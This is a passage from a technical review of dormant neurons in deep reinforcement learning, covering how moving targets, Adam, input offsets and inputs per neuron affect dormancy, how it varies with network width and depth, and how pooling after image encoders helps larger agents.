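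*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) describes this imbalance after labels change and when an agent updates its target network. In its experiments with re-randomised labels, default Adam soon became unstable and killed most of the ReLU units. According to *Adam on Local Time* (2024), earlier work found that making the size estimate adapt faster stopped the fraction of dead units from rising. Adam cannot be the only cause, since Sokar and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks using ordinary stochastic gradient descent with momentum and still saw the jumps.

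### More updates on the same experience

Dormancy also rose with the replay ratio in the games Sokar and colleagues examined, where they trained DQNs at ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Scores fell as dormancy rose. They suggested dormancy as a possible reason why high replay ratios are hard to use, but noted that this is difficult to establish conclusively.

The researchers also refreshed the target network more often at higher ratios, so that every agent made about 2,000 gradient updates between refreshes. For the same amount of play, an agent with a ratio of 2 therefore made eight times as many updates as one with a ratio of 0.25, and its targets changed eight times as often. Either difference could account for the additional dead units.

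The size of the updates also affects dormancy. At a replay ratio of 1, cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced dormancy in the game Demon Attack and improved the overall score across 17 games, but the share of dormant neurons remained high.

### Whether dormant neurons recover

Sokar and colleagues checked for recovery by comparing the neurons in the penultimate layer that were dormant at a given moment, $X$, with those found dormant earlier, $Y$. Their measure was the overlap coefficient:

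$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

The coefficient increased during training, which "The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" interprets as strong evidence that dormant neurons stay dormant. But the coefficient can miss recoveries if $Y$ includes every neuron ever found dormant. If 200 neurons had been dormant at some point and only 50 still were, the coefficient would be 1 even though 150 had recovered.

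Researchers permanently removed any neuron found dormant, and the agents performed as well as before. The same was true of SAC agents whose dormant neurons were removed every 200,000 steps. These agents evidently did not need the neurons to recover, though the neurons might have done so if left in place.

Dormancy can keep growing after the targets stop changing. Sokar and colleagues took a DQN with many dormant neurons and trained it to reproduce the outputs of a better agent, which were a fixed target. Its performance got worse and its dormant neurons increased. A freshly initialised network given the same task improved steadily, and its dormancy remained stable. Changing targets may therefore start a decline that continues after the targets are fixed. However, the old network differed from the new one in all its weights, so something other than its dormant neurons may have held it back.

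A downward push would also explain why leaky ReLU barely reduced dormancy, since the leaky slope doesn't prevent the push. A unit whose sums are all negative outputs 1% of their size, which can easily put it below the threshold of 0.1 that Sokar and colleagues used in this test. The output of such a unit is linear in its inputs, so the unit no longer adds to the range of functions the network can represent. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) notes that networks with leaky ReLU can lose plasticity too.

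Applying layer normalisation before the ReLU can help silent units recover. A unit's negative sum still affects the layer's mean and spread, and therefore the outputs of other units, so the silent unit's weights continue to receive some gradient. Adam turns even a small gradient into a step of nearly normal size, as *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) explains. In that paper's simulation, layer normalisation prevented the number of dead units from rising steadily under an optimiser similar to Adam, but it did not avoid dead units under plain gradient descent. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) also reports that methods which keep a layer from stretching or shrinking its signals can slow or even reverse the build-up of dormant ReLU units.

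### Inputs that lie far from zero

Moving targets explain why pushes occur, but not why some layers lose far more units than others. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) traces the difference largely to a layer's inputs. The agents learn to play Atari games with PPO, a method that adjusts the policy using fresh experience. An encoder with fixed random weights turns each screen into 3,136 numbers, which feed a trained layer of 64 ReLU units. Because the encoder never changes, Norton could measure and alter the layer's inputs before training began.

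The main quantity is the offset. Each screen's 3,136 numbers define a point in a space with 3,136 dimensions, and the screens of a whole game form a cloud of points. The offset is the distance from zero to the centre of the cloud, divided by the cloud's spread:

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average point and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the $j$-th number from screen to screen.

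Each unit is on for points on one side of a flat boundary and off for points on the other side. At the start of training, the boundaries have random orientations and pass through or near zero. If the points representing the screens surround zero, most boundaries divide them, so most units respond to some screens but not others. If the points are clustered tightly and far from zero, most boundaries miss them, and each of those units is either on for every screen or off for every screen. The units that are always off are dead from the start.

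Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, derived the fraction of units that are dead before training in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break another network's activations down into many separate features. The predicted fraction is $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\gamma$ is the offset, and $C$ is about 4.26 when the test uses 100,000 samples. An offset of 1 gives almost no dead units, 2.9 gives about 7%, and 27.5 gives about 44%. The fraction never exceeds half, because a random boundary is as likely to leave a unit always on as always off.

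In Atari, the offset depends mostly on the look of the screen. A bright background that never changes moves the cloud away from zero, and pixels that vary spread it out. A random encoder leaves the offset roughly as it was, so the next layer inherits it from the game:

| Game | Pixels that change | Typical offset after the encoder | Live units of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6.3% | 27.54 | 1 to 11 |
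| Breakout | 16.5% | 2.90 | 15 to 21 |
| Space Invaders | 31.5% | 1.34 | 35 to 44 |

The games differ in many other ways, and the live units and offsets come from different runs, so the table shows only a correlation. Norton therefore changed the offset within each game. In Pong, subtracting the average screen from every screen lowered the offset from 23–33 to about 0.7. The six agents trained without this subtraction had 3 to 6 live units out of 64, while the six trained with it had 59 to 63. A unit counts as live if its sum is positive on at least 1% of screens. With this measure, unlike a relative score, one very active unit cannot make the others look dormant.

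Adding a fixed list of numbers to the encoder's output, which changes the offset but not the screens, had the same effect. Lowering the offset this way left 56 to 63 live units, and raising it left 2 or 3. In Breakout, all 24 agents with a raised offset ended with fewer live units than any of the six unaltered agents. The correlation across those 30 agents was −0.75, slightly weaker than the −0.8 Norton had set in advance as the passing threshold.

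Some of the dead units in Pong must have died during training. At most about half should have been dead before it began, but 58 to 61 of the 64 were dead at the end. Norton does not establish how many units die at each stage in the agents. Sparse autoencoders trained on activations from the language model GPT-2 give clearer evidence of deaths during training. At four times the natural offset, 84% of units were dead after training, compared with 0.2% at the natural offset. Most of these had been alive at the start, and most of the deaths occurred within the first 50 updates.

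Nakatsuka and Kubo's equation suggests why a large offset is also dangerous once training starts. When the average input is large compared with the variation around it, $\mu \cdot x_n$ is large and positive for nearly every example, so one update moves the unit's sum in the same direction on almost all the data. If the average is zero, the effects on different examples largely cancel, apart from the change in the bias.

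*Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* found that centring did little to prevent dead units, but it tested a different kind of centring from Norton's. The earlier experiments subtracted the average across the units of a layer separately for each input, as layer normalisation does, whereas Norton subtracted the average across the data. Subtracting the average across units can leave a unit negative on every input, as long as other units are positive.

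The agent experiments are limited to three games and small networks, mostly with one run per encoder and setting, and repeated runs of one Breakout encoder differed by up to 7 live units. Changing the offset changed the overall size of the inputs, which could by itself affect the units. In the GPT-2 tests, units still died although the input size stayed constant, but a penalty on active features became relatively stronger as the offset rose. When Norton adjusted or removed that penalty, deaths still rose overall with the offset, though not at every level.

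Most agents also train their encoder. When Norton's Pong agents did so, the offset fell from between 24 and 34 to about 0.4 without any subtraction. The next layer dropped to between 16 and 23 live units within the first half-million steps, then recovered to 63 or 64. Silent units can therefore become active again when the layers before them change, although Norton did not test whether the falling offset caused the recovery.

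### The number of inputs per neuron

Norton's second quantity is the step size, which is how far one update can move a unit's input sum. Under Adam, an update with steady gradients changes each weight by at most about the learning rate. If all the changes push the sum in the same direction, they move it by roughly the learning rate times the number of inputs, for inputs of a given size. At Norton's learning rate of 0.00025, that product is 0.78 for a unit with 3,136 inputs and 0.016 for one with 64.

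Each unit in the agents' first trained layer has 3,136 inputs, and each unit in the second has 64. In unaltered Breakout agents, the first layer lost a median of 75% of its units and the second lost 27%. The first layer lost the larger share under 12 of the 15 ways of counting that Norton compared. Dividing the first layer's learning rate by 49, the ratio of the two input counts, left 36 to 46 of its units alive instead of 9 to 26.

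Image classifiers allowed a more direct test. Norton varied the number of inputs and measured how much the learning rate had to fall to keep the same number of units alive. If the reasoning is right, doubling the inputs should require halving the learning rate, an exponent of 1. The estimate was 1.16, or 0.92 without the largest network. In sparse autoencoders the exponent was 0.67, outside the range set in advance, and it reached 0.97 only after a correction made once the result was known. Norton considers this evidence weaker than the evidence for the offset. The difference between the two layers could also have another explanation, because each additional ReLU layer can shift the balance of positive and negative weights.

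If the step-size account is correct, neurons in larger networks would be more prone to going dormant. Making every layer four times wider gives each neuron in the following layers four times as many inputs. In a standard DQN, each neuron in the layer after the encoder would have 12,544 inputs instead of 3,136. Standard initialisation makes the starting weights smaller as inputs are added, which stops the input sum from growing in proportion, but Adam's steps do not shrink in the same way. At an unchanged learning rate, an update could therefore move the sum up to four times as far and more easily push a neuron below zero on all its data.

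This is an inference from small networks, and Norton did not test it by widening the encoder of a trained agent. If it is correct, lowering the learning rate in proportion to the number of inputs should remove the extra risk. It also fits an observation Norton cites that pooling the encoder's output in widened agents gave the next layer fewer inputs and fewer dormant neurons. Not all measurements of dormancy at different widths fit it.

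### Few live units and good performance

Agents with very few live units can still play well. In an earlier study, *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained similar agents for much longer. Five Pong agents finished with scores of 16 to 20 out of a possible 21, with 3 to 8 of 64 units live. Three Breakout agents scored 221, 303 and 351 with 20 to 23 live units, compared with 388 for an agent with a trained encoder. The Pong agents needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as a trained-encoder agent to reach an average score of zero.

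In a related group of Pong agents, silencing the few live units reduced the score to −21, the lowest possible, while silencing the others made almost no difference. The set of live units had settled after 15 to 30 million steps, but scores did not become positive until 35 to 105 million steps later, so the other units cannot have died because the agent had finished learning. The same game could end with 3 live units or 63 depending on the offset, so in the later paper Norton withdrew the earlier study's interpretation of the number of live units as a measure of a game's complexity.

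Keeping more units alive did not reliably improve learning. The Breakout agents trained at the reduced learning rate had more live units but scored lower than every agent trained at the usual rate, although the lower rate may itself have slowed learning. Subtracting the average screen in Breakout raised the number of live units to between 30 and 37 without clearly improving the average training score. In a set of image classifiers, raising the offset reduced the number of live units from 58 to 19 of 64, but accuracy rose from 92.8% to 96.4%.

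In Pong, however, every agent with a frozen encoder reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps when the average screen was subtracted from its input, while none of the unaltered agents did so in 50 million. The subtraction changed both the inputs and the number of live units, so either could explain the faster learning.

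## Whether dormancy grows with network size

If the step-size explanation is right, a larger share of neurons should go dormant in a wider network unless the learning rate is lowered. The evidence for this is mixed. Widening a DQN left its dormant share roughly unchanged. In several other agents the share rose with size, though some of those agents still performed better when made larger.

### Wider DQNs

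Sokar and colleagues tested DQN agents with every convolutional and fully connected layer at one, two and four times its standard width. They trained each agent at a replay ratio of 1 for 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual length. The percentage of dormant neurons was similar at all three widths, and ReDo lowered it sharply at each. Without ReDo, the wider agents scored at most slightly better than the standard one.

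Earlier work on supervised learning had found that widening a network reduces conflict between the gradients of different examples and speeds up training. The researchers reasoned that if this carried over to reinforcement learning, larger networks should have a smaller share of dormant neurons.

The result also fits poorly with the step-size account, which predicts a rise in dormancy. At the learning rate used, 0.0000625, and with the standard 3,136 inputs to the layer after the encoder, one Adam update can move a neuron's input sum by about 0.20 for inputs of size 1. Quadrupling the encoder's width raises that figure to 0.78, the same as in Norton's Breakout agents, which lost most of that layer's neurons. But those agents had frozen encoders, and a trained encoder may bring its outputs closer to zero, which would make large steps less likely to leave neurons dormant.

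### SimBa agents with 4.5 and 109 million parameters

Ma and colleagues started from SimBa, which combines residual connections with layer normalisation. Their baseline critic has two residual blocks and a width of 512, and the actor has one block and a width of 128, for a total of about 4.5 million parameters. The team multiplied the width or depth of both networks and trained them on the dog and humanoid tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, usually with eight seeds. They used SAC and DDPG, a similar actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action instead of a distribution over actions.

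Doubling the width improved performance, but widening the network further reduced it, as did any increase in depth over the baseline. The best of these dense networks, in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, had about 17 million parameters.

To find out what goes wrong, Ma and colleagues compared the 4.5-million-parameter network with one of 109 million on two of the hardest tasks. The small network's dormant share and gradient size stayed healthy throughout training, but in the later stages the large network's critic had a rising dormant share and its gradients collapsed. On the humanoid running task, the large critic's features also had a markedly lower effective rank. The printed formula for this rank counts the singular values above a fixed threshold, so a difference in the overall size of the features could account for part of the gap.

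Parameter counts suggest that the large network is wider than the small one but no deeper. A SimBa block expands its input to four times the width and then compresses it again, which takes about eight times the square of the width in weights. Two blocks with a width of 2,560, five times the baseline, therefore need

$$2 \times 8 \times 2560^2 \approx 105 \text{ million}$$

weights. An actor of width 640 adds about 3 million, and the input layers supply most of the rest. No other combination of the widths and depths tested comes as close to 109 million. If this is right, width alone was enough to raise dormancy in these agents.

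The actor's dormancy barely changed, but the actor was too small to test whether large actors go dormant. Even in the large agent, it has only about 3 million weights, fewer than the critic in the small agent.

Ma and colleagues use the same relative score as Sokar and colleagues but do not report the threshold $\tau$. SimBa's residual connections and layer normalisation can also distort that score, as Liu and colleagues showed in a similar architecture. The gradient collapse is useful supporting evidence because it does not depend on how dormant neurons are counted. But it concerns the whole network, and a network can have small gradients without having many dormant neurons.

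### Sparse networks of the same size

Ma and colleagues then deleted randomly chosen weights before training and never restored them. They tried removing between 10% and 90% of the weights from both the small and the large network. The large network did better the more weights they removed, with returns up to 40% higher than the unpruned version's on some tasks. The small network improved a little with light pruning and got much worse with heavy pruning. Removing 90% of the weights leaves the large network with about 11 million but the small one with fewer than half a million, which is probably too few for these tasks.

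In another test, the researchers made the networks larger but kept the number of trainable weights at 17 million, the same as in the best dense network. The larger sparse networks outperformed that dense network.

The sparse networks also avoided the late rise in dormancy and the collapse in gradients, and their effective rank increased towards its maximum of 256. Since heavy pruning helped the large agents and hurt the small ones, it does address the failure to scale. It doesn't identify dormancy as the cause, because pruning changed several other things as well:

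- The sparse networks' weights stayed smaller overall.
- Gradients from different training examples interfered with each other less.
- Before training even began, the sparse networks scored higher on a measure of bias towards simple functions.

Pruning also gives each neuron fewer inputs. Removing 90% of the connections leaves a neuron that had 2,560 inputs with about 256, so a single Adam update can move its input sum only about a tenth as far. If the step-size explanation is right, this should reduce dormancy. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require lowering the dense network's learning rate by a similar factor.

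### What the reset test can tell

Ma and colleagues also used resets to diagnose lost plasticity. Reinitialising the large dense network during training substantially improved its performance. Reinitialising the large sparse network gave no benefit and may have slightly harmed performance by interrupting learning.

The dense agent's trouble must therefore come at least partly from the state its network reaches during training. If a network of that size were unsuitable for the task, restarting it from random weights would not help. The test also suggests that the sparse network had lost little or no plasticity.

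But besides reviving dormant neurons, a reset shrinks weights that have grown too large, restores the diversity of the features and erases overfitting to early experience. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, even in a network with no dormant neurons. Reviving only the dormant neurons and leaving the other weights unchanged would be a more specific test of the dormancy explanation.

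### A wider critic for agents that learn from images

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues widened only the critic in DrQ-v2, an actor-critic agent for image-based control. On two Control Suite tasks, with five seeds each, performance improved gradually as the dense critic was widened. Removing 80% of the weights from the wider critics improved performance much more.

On a task in which a four-legged robot learns to run, many neurons in a dense critic four times the usual width became inactive, and sparsity reduced the problem. This resembles the SimBa result but differs in two ways. The published results compare levels of sparsity only at the fourfold width, so they do not show that a critic of normal width had fewer inactive neurons. Also, the measure counts the neurons whose output is above zero on a given input, without averaging over inputs, so it can count healthy neurons as inactive.

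Dense critics still improved with width on these tasks, even if the wider critic did have more dormant neurons. Dormancy may have limited the improvement.

### Deeper networks, more tasks and networks that grow

Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured dormancy in PQN, which uses layer normalisation and has neither a replay buffer nor a target network. They kept the encoder fixed and varied the fully connected layers after it, giving networks of 2.4 to 80 million parameters. The share of dormant neurons grew with depth, while effective rank and scores fell. The deep agents collapsed and the shallow ones did not, even though the widest shallow network has 27.7 million parameters and the narrowest of the deepest networks has 4.5 million, so total size cannot explain the difference.

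Dormancy can also rise while performance improves. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, trained single SAC agents on 10 or 50 robot-arm tasks at once. The actor and critic were plain networks with three hidden layers, and the researchers varied the width of these layers. With 10 tasks, the dormant share increased with width and was highest at 4,096 neurons per layer. The success rate also kept improving, though with diminishing returns. With 50 tasks, there was almost no dormancy at any of the sizes tested.

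McLean and colleagues suggest that dormancy depends on a network's capacity relative to the variety of its tasks. On this view, a very wide network uses more of its neurons to learn fifty tasks than to learn ten. If so, some of the dormant neurons in the 10-task agents were spare capacity, and losing them did little harm. The 50-task agents had less dormancy even though they trained for longer, since each agent trained for 2 million steps per task.

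*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports an apparently opposite effect of size. Its agent enlarges its network at intervals during training, and the share of dormant neurons drops steeply right after each expansion. The paper takes this as a sign that expansion reactivates parts of the network. However, adding active neurons lowers the share even if no dormant ones recover. If 300 of 1,000 neurons are dormant and the expansion adds 1,000 active ones, the share falls from 30% to 15% with the same 300 still dormant. The drops are therefore weak evidence about networks that are large from the start, whose neurons have all been training for equally long.

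### The share and the number of live neurons

A rising dormant share leaves a wider layer with fewer live neurons only if it passes a certain level. A layer of $N$ neurons with a dormant share $d$ has $N(1-d)$ live ones. If the layer becomes $k$ times wider, the number of live neurons stays the same only when the share reaches

$$d' = 1 - \frac{1-d}{k}$$

If 20% of neurons are dormant, a layer of 512 has about 410 active neurons and a layer of 2,048 has about 1,638. The dormant share in the wider layer would have to reach 80% to bring its active neurons down to about 410.

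The share of dormant neurons stayed constant in the widened DQNs, so the number of live neurons grew in proportion to width. The widest agent had about four times as many live neurons as the standard one, and up to sixteen times as many connections between live neurons in neighbouring layers, yet it scored at most slightly better. A shortage of live neurons therefore cannot explain why widening the network helped so little. Dormancy might still hold back agents of every width, which would be a good reason to treat it.

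Where the dormant share rises with network size, the size of the rise determines whether dormancy alone could leave the larger network with too few live neurons. The best dense SimBa critic is 1,024 neurons wide. Even if none of those neurons are dormant, a critic 2,560 neurons wide has more live neurons unless at least 60% of its own are dormant. Below that level, dormancy would waste part of the added capacity, but it could not by itself make the larger critic worse by leaving it with fewer live neurons.

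The number of live neurons is an imperfect measure of capacity. Two neurons that always respond in the same way add only one direction to a layer's features, and the falling effective rank of the large SimBa critic suggests that its live neurons may have become more redundant. An average over the whole network can also hide a shortage in particular layers. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), for example, dormant neurons were concentrated in only a few layers of an image encoder. A layer that loses nearly all its neurons can limit the information that reaches later layers unless a residual connection bypasses it.

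In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 image classifiers of several widths on CIFAR-10. Wider networks ended with a larger share of dead neurons under both Adam and gradient descent with momentum, but they also had more live neurons. The labels never changed, so dormancy can rise with width even without moving targets.

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues offer two reasons for the rise. Adding randomly initialised neurons makes early training noisier, and the usual initialisation gives each weight a smaller starting value in a wider network, which may leave a neuron closer to the point at which it switches off. They illustrate the effect of a smaller starting value with a single weight $w$ that moves at random and dies if it reaches zero. Its chance of surviving until time $t$ is

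$$P(w_t > 0) = \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{w_0}{\sqrt{2\eta t}}\right)$$

where $w_0$ is the starting value, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and erf is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. A smaller starting value or a higher learning rate makes death more likely.

Suppose each neuron in a layer of 512 has an 84% chance of survival. Quadrupling the width to 2,048 typically halves the starting value, which lowers the chance to 52%. The dead share triples from 16% to 48%, but the number of live neurons still rises from about 430 to about 1,070. In this model, quadrupling the width always at least doubles the number of live neurons.

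The model is only a rough guide, because a real neuron's output depends on the sum of many weighted inputs. That sum starts at about the same size in a wider network, so smaller individual weights do not clearly put a neuron closer to switching off.

In one set of small agents, extra width seems to have added no active neurons. Norton trained Pong agents with frozen random encoders and fully connected layers of 32, 64 or 128 neurons. Between 3 and 14 neurons in the first fully connected layer were active, regardless of width. If 8 were active at every width, the inactive share would rise from 75% with 32 neurons to 94% with 128.

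Neither the offset nor the number of inputs explains this result, because the encoder was not widened and supplied 3,136 numbers at every width. If each neuron had the same independent chance of dying, quadrupling the width should have left about four times as many alive. Norton took the stable number of live neurons as a sign of how many the game requires, which fit the view of complexity he later withdrew. The experiment may also have been too small to detect an increase, because results varied more between random seeds than between widths.

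### Possible reasons for the conflict

The main comparisons in agents with trained encoders, or with no need for one, are as follows:

| Agent and study | What grew | Dormant share | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN on Atari, Sokar and colleagues | Width, up to 4 times | About the same | At most slightly better |
| SAC and DDPG with SimBa, Ma and colleagues | Size, from 4.5 to 109 million parameters | Rose in the critic | Worse beyond about 17 million |
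| PQN on Atari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Depth | Rose | Worse |
| SAC on 10 robot tasks, McLean and colleagues | Width, up to 4,096 | Rose | Better |
| SAC on 50 robot tasks, McLean and colleagues | Width | Almost none at any size | Better |

These results do not divide neatly by algorithm. PQN learns values and plays Atari, as DQN does, but its dormant share rose as the network grew. In SAC, dormancy rose with network size when there were 10 tasks, but there was almost none with 50. The effect of size on DQN's scores also differs between studies. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that scores fell consistently as they enlarged the network, while Sokar and colleagues saw no such loss. The first group made only the fully connected layers deeper and wider, while the second widened both those layers and the encoder. Either difference could matter more than the algorithm.

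Dormancy rose with network size in SimBa and PQN even though both use layer normalisation, so layer normalisation does not reliably prevent the rise. Dormancy also rose in plain networks without layer normalisation, which were trained on 10 robot tasks.

The DQNs may also have been too small for the effect to appear. A standard DQN has about 1.7 million weights and one with four times the width has about 27 million, while the large SimBa agent has 109 million. Ma and colleagues measured dormancy in only two sizes of dense network, so their results do not show where the rise begins. Dormancy would be a better candidate for the cause of the decline if the rise began only after the best size of 17 million than if it began well before, while performance was still improving. Absolute size cannot fully explain the different results, because the inactive share rose in Norton's tiny networks.

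The threshold could account for some of the disagreement. For agents at a replay ratio of 1, Sokar and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, which includes weakly active neurons as well as silent ones. The total could therefore stay similar across widths even if the share of silent neurons rose and the share of weakly active ones fell. Norton counted a neuron as active if its mean output exceeded 0.01, and Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also used an absolute cut-off of 0.01. With an absolute cut-off, unlike a relative score, the measured share of inactive neurons can be larger in a wider layer merely because all the outputs are smaller.

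Training length has a less obvious effect. The SimBa agents showed a rise after at most about 2 million updates, fewer than the roughly 2.5 million the DQNs made. The 50-task agents trained for 100 million steps and showed almost none. Long training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a rise. But the large SimBa critic deteriorated only late in training, so a comparison that stops early could miss a difference between sizes. The wider DQNs might have come to differ from the standard one over the usual 200 million frames.

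Depth seems to cause problems more consistently than width. Ota and colleagues found that widening a network improved performance steadily at almost every depth they tried, while making it deeper did not. The PQN result is consistent with this. But depth does not explain the conflicting results on dormancy, because the share of dormant neurons also rose with width alone in the 10-task agents and, if the parameter counts are a good guide, in SimBa.

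One remaining difference is how much dormancy the smallest network had. The DQNs trained at four times their default replay ratio, and updating that often produces many dormant neurons even without widening, whereas the small SimBa network had few. If frequent updates had already made most of the susceptible neurons in the standard DQN dormant, widening it might have had little further effect on the dormant share. Repeating the width comparison at the default replay ratio of 0.25, where the standard network has fewer dormant neurons, would test this.

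## The layer after the image encoder

A network's overall share of dormant neurons does not show which layers they are in. For agents that learn from images, several researchers attribute much of the difficulty of scaling up networks to the connection between the encoder and the first fully connected (dense) layer. In a standard DQN, this connection contains about 95% of the weights.

### How flattening produces so many weights

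The encoder's output is still laid out like an image. In a standard DQN it consists of 64 feature maps. Each is a 7 × 7 grid of numbers that show how strongly one learned feature, such as an edge or a moving dot, appears in each part of the screen. A dense layer takes a plain list as its input, so the agent flattens the maps, writing all 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers one after another. Every neuron in the dense layer has its own weight for each of these numbers. With $C$ maps of height $H$ and width $W$, and $N$ neurons, the number of weights is

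$$H \times W \times C \times N$$

With 512 neurons, this connection has about 1.6 million weights. Making the whole network four times wider multiplies both $C$ and $N$ by four, so the connection grows sixteenfold, to about 25.7 million weights.

Flattening also hides which numbers came from neighbouring parts of the screen. A ball on the left activates different cells of a map than the same ball on the right, and the dense layer has unrelated weights for those cells. It therefore has to learn separately what the ball means in each place.

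Global average pooling replaces each map with its average before the dense layer:

$$\bar F_c = \frac{F_{11c} + F_{12c} + \dots + F_{HWc}}{HW}$$

Here $\bar F_c$ is the average of map $c$, and $F_{ijc}$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of that map. The dense layer now receives 64 numbers instead of 3,136, which reduces its original 1.6 million weights to 32,768.

| Version of the DQN | Inputs per neuron | Neurons | Weights |
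|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,136 | 512 | 1,605,632 |
| Encoder and dense layer 4 times wider | 12,544 | 2,048 | 25,690,112 |
| Dense layer alone 16 times wider | 3,136 | 8,192 | 25,690,112 |
| Standard, with pooling | 64 | 512 | 32,768 |
| Encoder and dense layer 4 times wider, with pooling | 256 | 2,048 | 524,288 |

An average does not record where in the map a feature appeared, and position matters in a game like Pong. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Impoola* that some of that information can survive, because convolutional layers can learn absolute positions from the zeros that pad the edges of the image.

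### Dormant neurons in the dense layer

Sokar and Castro (2025) argue in *Mind the GAP!* that this connection is the main reason larger image-based agents perform worse. They studied Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN, with the Impala network, whose 15-layer residual encoder usually outperforms the DQN encoder. Their main analyses cover 20 Atari games, with five seeds per game and 200 million environment steps per run.

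They first made every layer four times wider and counted dormant neurons at the end of training. A large share of the neurons in the dense layer were dormant, but only a small share of those in the encoder were. The dormancy threshold was only 0.001, which excludes the weakly active neurons that a threshold of 0.1 would count, so those neurons cannot explain the result.

Sokar and Castro took this as a sign that enlarging the network mostly damages the plasticity of the dense layer. But they counted dormant neurons by layer only in the widened network. The dense layer may have had the most dormant neurons at the standard width too, in which case widening did not cause the imbalance. Unless more than 75% of the widened layer was dormant, it still had at least as many active neurons as the standard layer has in total.

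The researchers next tested performance directly by enlarging only the dense layer, keeping the encoder at its normal size, until the network had as many parameters as the one with every layer widened. The two networks performed almost equally badly, so enlarging the dense layer alone was enough to cause nearly all of the drop in performance.

Widening only the dense layer adds neurons but leaves the number of inputs to each neuron unchanged, as the table shows for a DQN. Widening the encoder as well gives each neuron four times as many inputs. Performance fell about equally in both cases, so the drop does not seem to require more inputs per neuron. The step-size account relies on those extra inputs to explain why dormancy is greater in wider networks, though dormancy might still have differed between the two networks. Norton notes that Sokar and Castro did not test why neurons in this layer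 go dormant. The layer can also stay mostly active, as it did in Norton's much smaller Breakout agents with trained encoders, where a median of 53 of its 64 neurons stayed active.

In a third experiment, Sokar and Castro kept the enlarged dense layer but made the encoder deeper, so that it supplied more abstract features. (The main text mentions four extra residual blocks, the appendix two.) Performance improved greatly, so a large dense layer can evidently work well with suitable inputs. They also mapped which parts of the screen most affected the output. The enlarged network without the deeper encoder responded to irrelevant background, which suggests that it had trouble combining the encoder's features into something useful.

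Another possible reason the deeper encoder helped is that its extra blocks may have shrunk the feature maps, giving the dense layer fewer inputs. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, adding a fourth stage to the Impala encoder reduced the feature maps from 12 × 12 to 6 × 6, and performance improved. The paper suggests that the smaller dense layer may have been part of the reason.

### Pooling and the benefit of size

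If the connection is the problem, shrinking it should allow larger networks to help. Sokar and Castro tested this by using global average pooling with the dense layer at one, two, four and eight times its usual width. Performance fell as the layer grew without pooling, but agents with pooling did much better across these widths, and the larger networks became useful.

Agents with pooling also kept performing well when a second dense layer was added, even when the dense layers were made wider too. Without pooling, the second layer lowered scores, and the extra width lowered them further. Pooling also helped at replay ratios above the default of 0.25, with the original DQN encoder, and on the full set of 60 Atari games. It outperformed weight decay and layer normalisation, as well as the more complicated remedies of pruning and a mixture of experts.

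The enlarged networks with pooling had fewer dormant neurons than those without it, and their features were smaller in overall size. Pooling also restored the benefit of network size, as the dormancy explanation would predict from the drop in dormant neurons.

Trumpp and colleagues found the same remedy independently. While they were testing a pruning method, a programming mistake removed nearly all the weights from the dense layer but left the rest of the network alone, and the agent still performed well. They then added global average pooling to Impala and called the result Impoola. They tested it with PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, so agents can be tested on levels they have never seen. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher than the largest Impala network on unseen levels, with 35% fewer parameters.

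These results concern agents that learn from images, and Sokar and Castro leave open whether the results extend to other agents. The SimBa agents and the multi-task robot agents receive measurements such as joint positions, so they have no feature maps to flatten. Their rise in dormancy must have another source.

### Dormancy, weight count and better features

Pooling changes too much at once for its effects to prove that dormant neurons caused the failure. In a DQN, it cuts the number of weights between the encoder and the dense layer by a factor of 49 and gives the dense layer a different kind of input. Either change could improve the agent and reduce dormancy as a side effect. A few comparisons help separate these possibilities.

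The number of weights cannot be the full explanation. Global max pooling reduces each map to its largest value instead of its average, so the dense layer has the same number of weights either way. Yet Sokar and Castro found that max pooling performed worse in Rainbow. They suggest that an average retains more information about the whole map.

In *Don't flatten, tokenize!*, Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) make a second comparison that keeps the number of weights the same. They split the encoder's output into tokens, one for each grid position, and applied the same weights to every token. Scrambling the output in a fixed way before splitting it left the number and size of the tokens unchanged but gave the worst performance of all the schemes they compared, so keeping together the features that describe one part of the screen matters in itself. In a simpler test without a mixture of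 experts, they applied a shared dense layer to each token and then summed or averaged the results. This could substantially improve a reduced version of Rainbow, although the benefit depended on the architecture and on whether they summed or averaged. A single-expert version brought no clear gain in DQN, so the remedy may not work in that agent, which the 2023 study used to compare dormancy across widths.

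Pooling also makes an agent less sensitive to where objects are. Trumpp and colleagues moved the characters in a game across a fixed background and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. They changed substantially for Impala and much less for Impoola. The largest gains from pooling came in games where the view does not follow the player's character, so objects of the same kind appear all over the screen. In two games where the view does follow the character, Impala learned better at first, but its advantage faded in the harder versions. An agent that treats an object similarly wherever it appears has less to learn, and this benefit does not depend on how many neurons are dormant.

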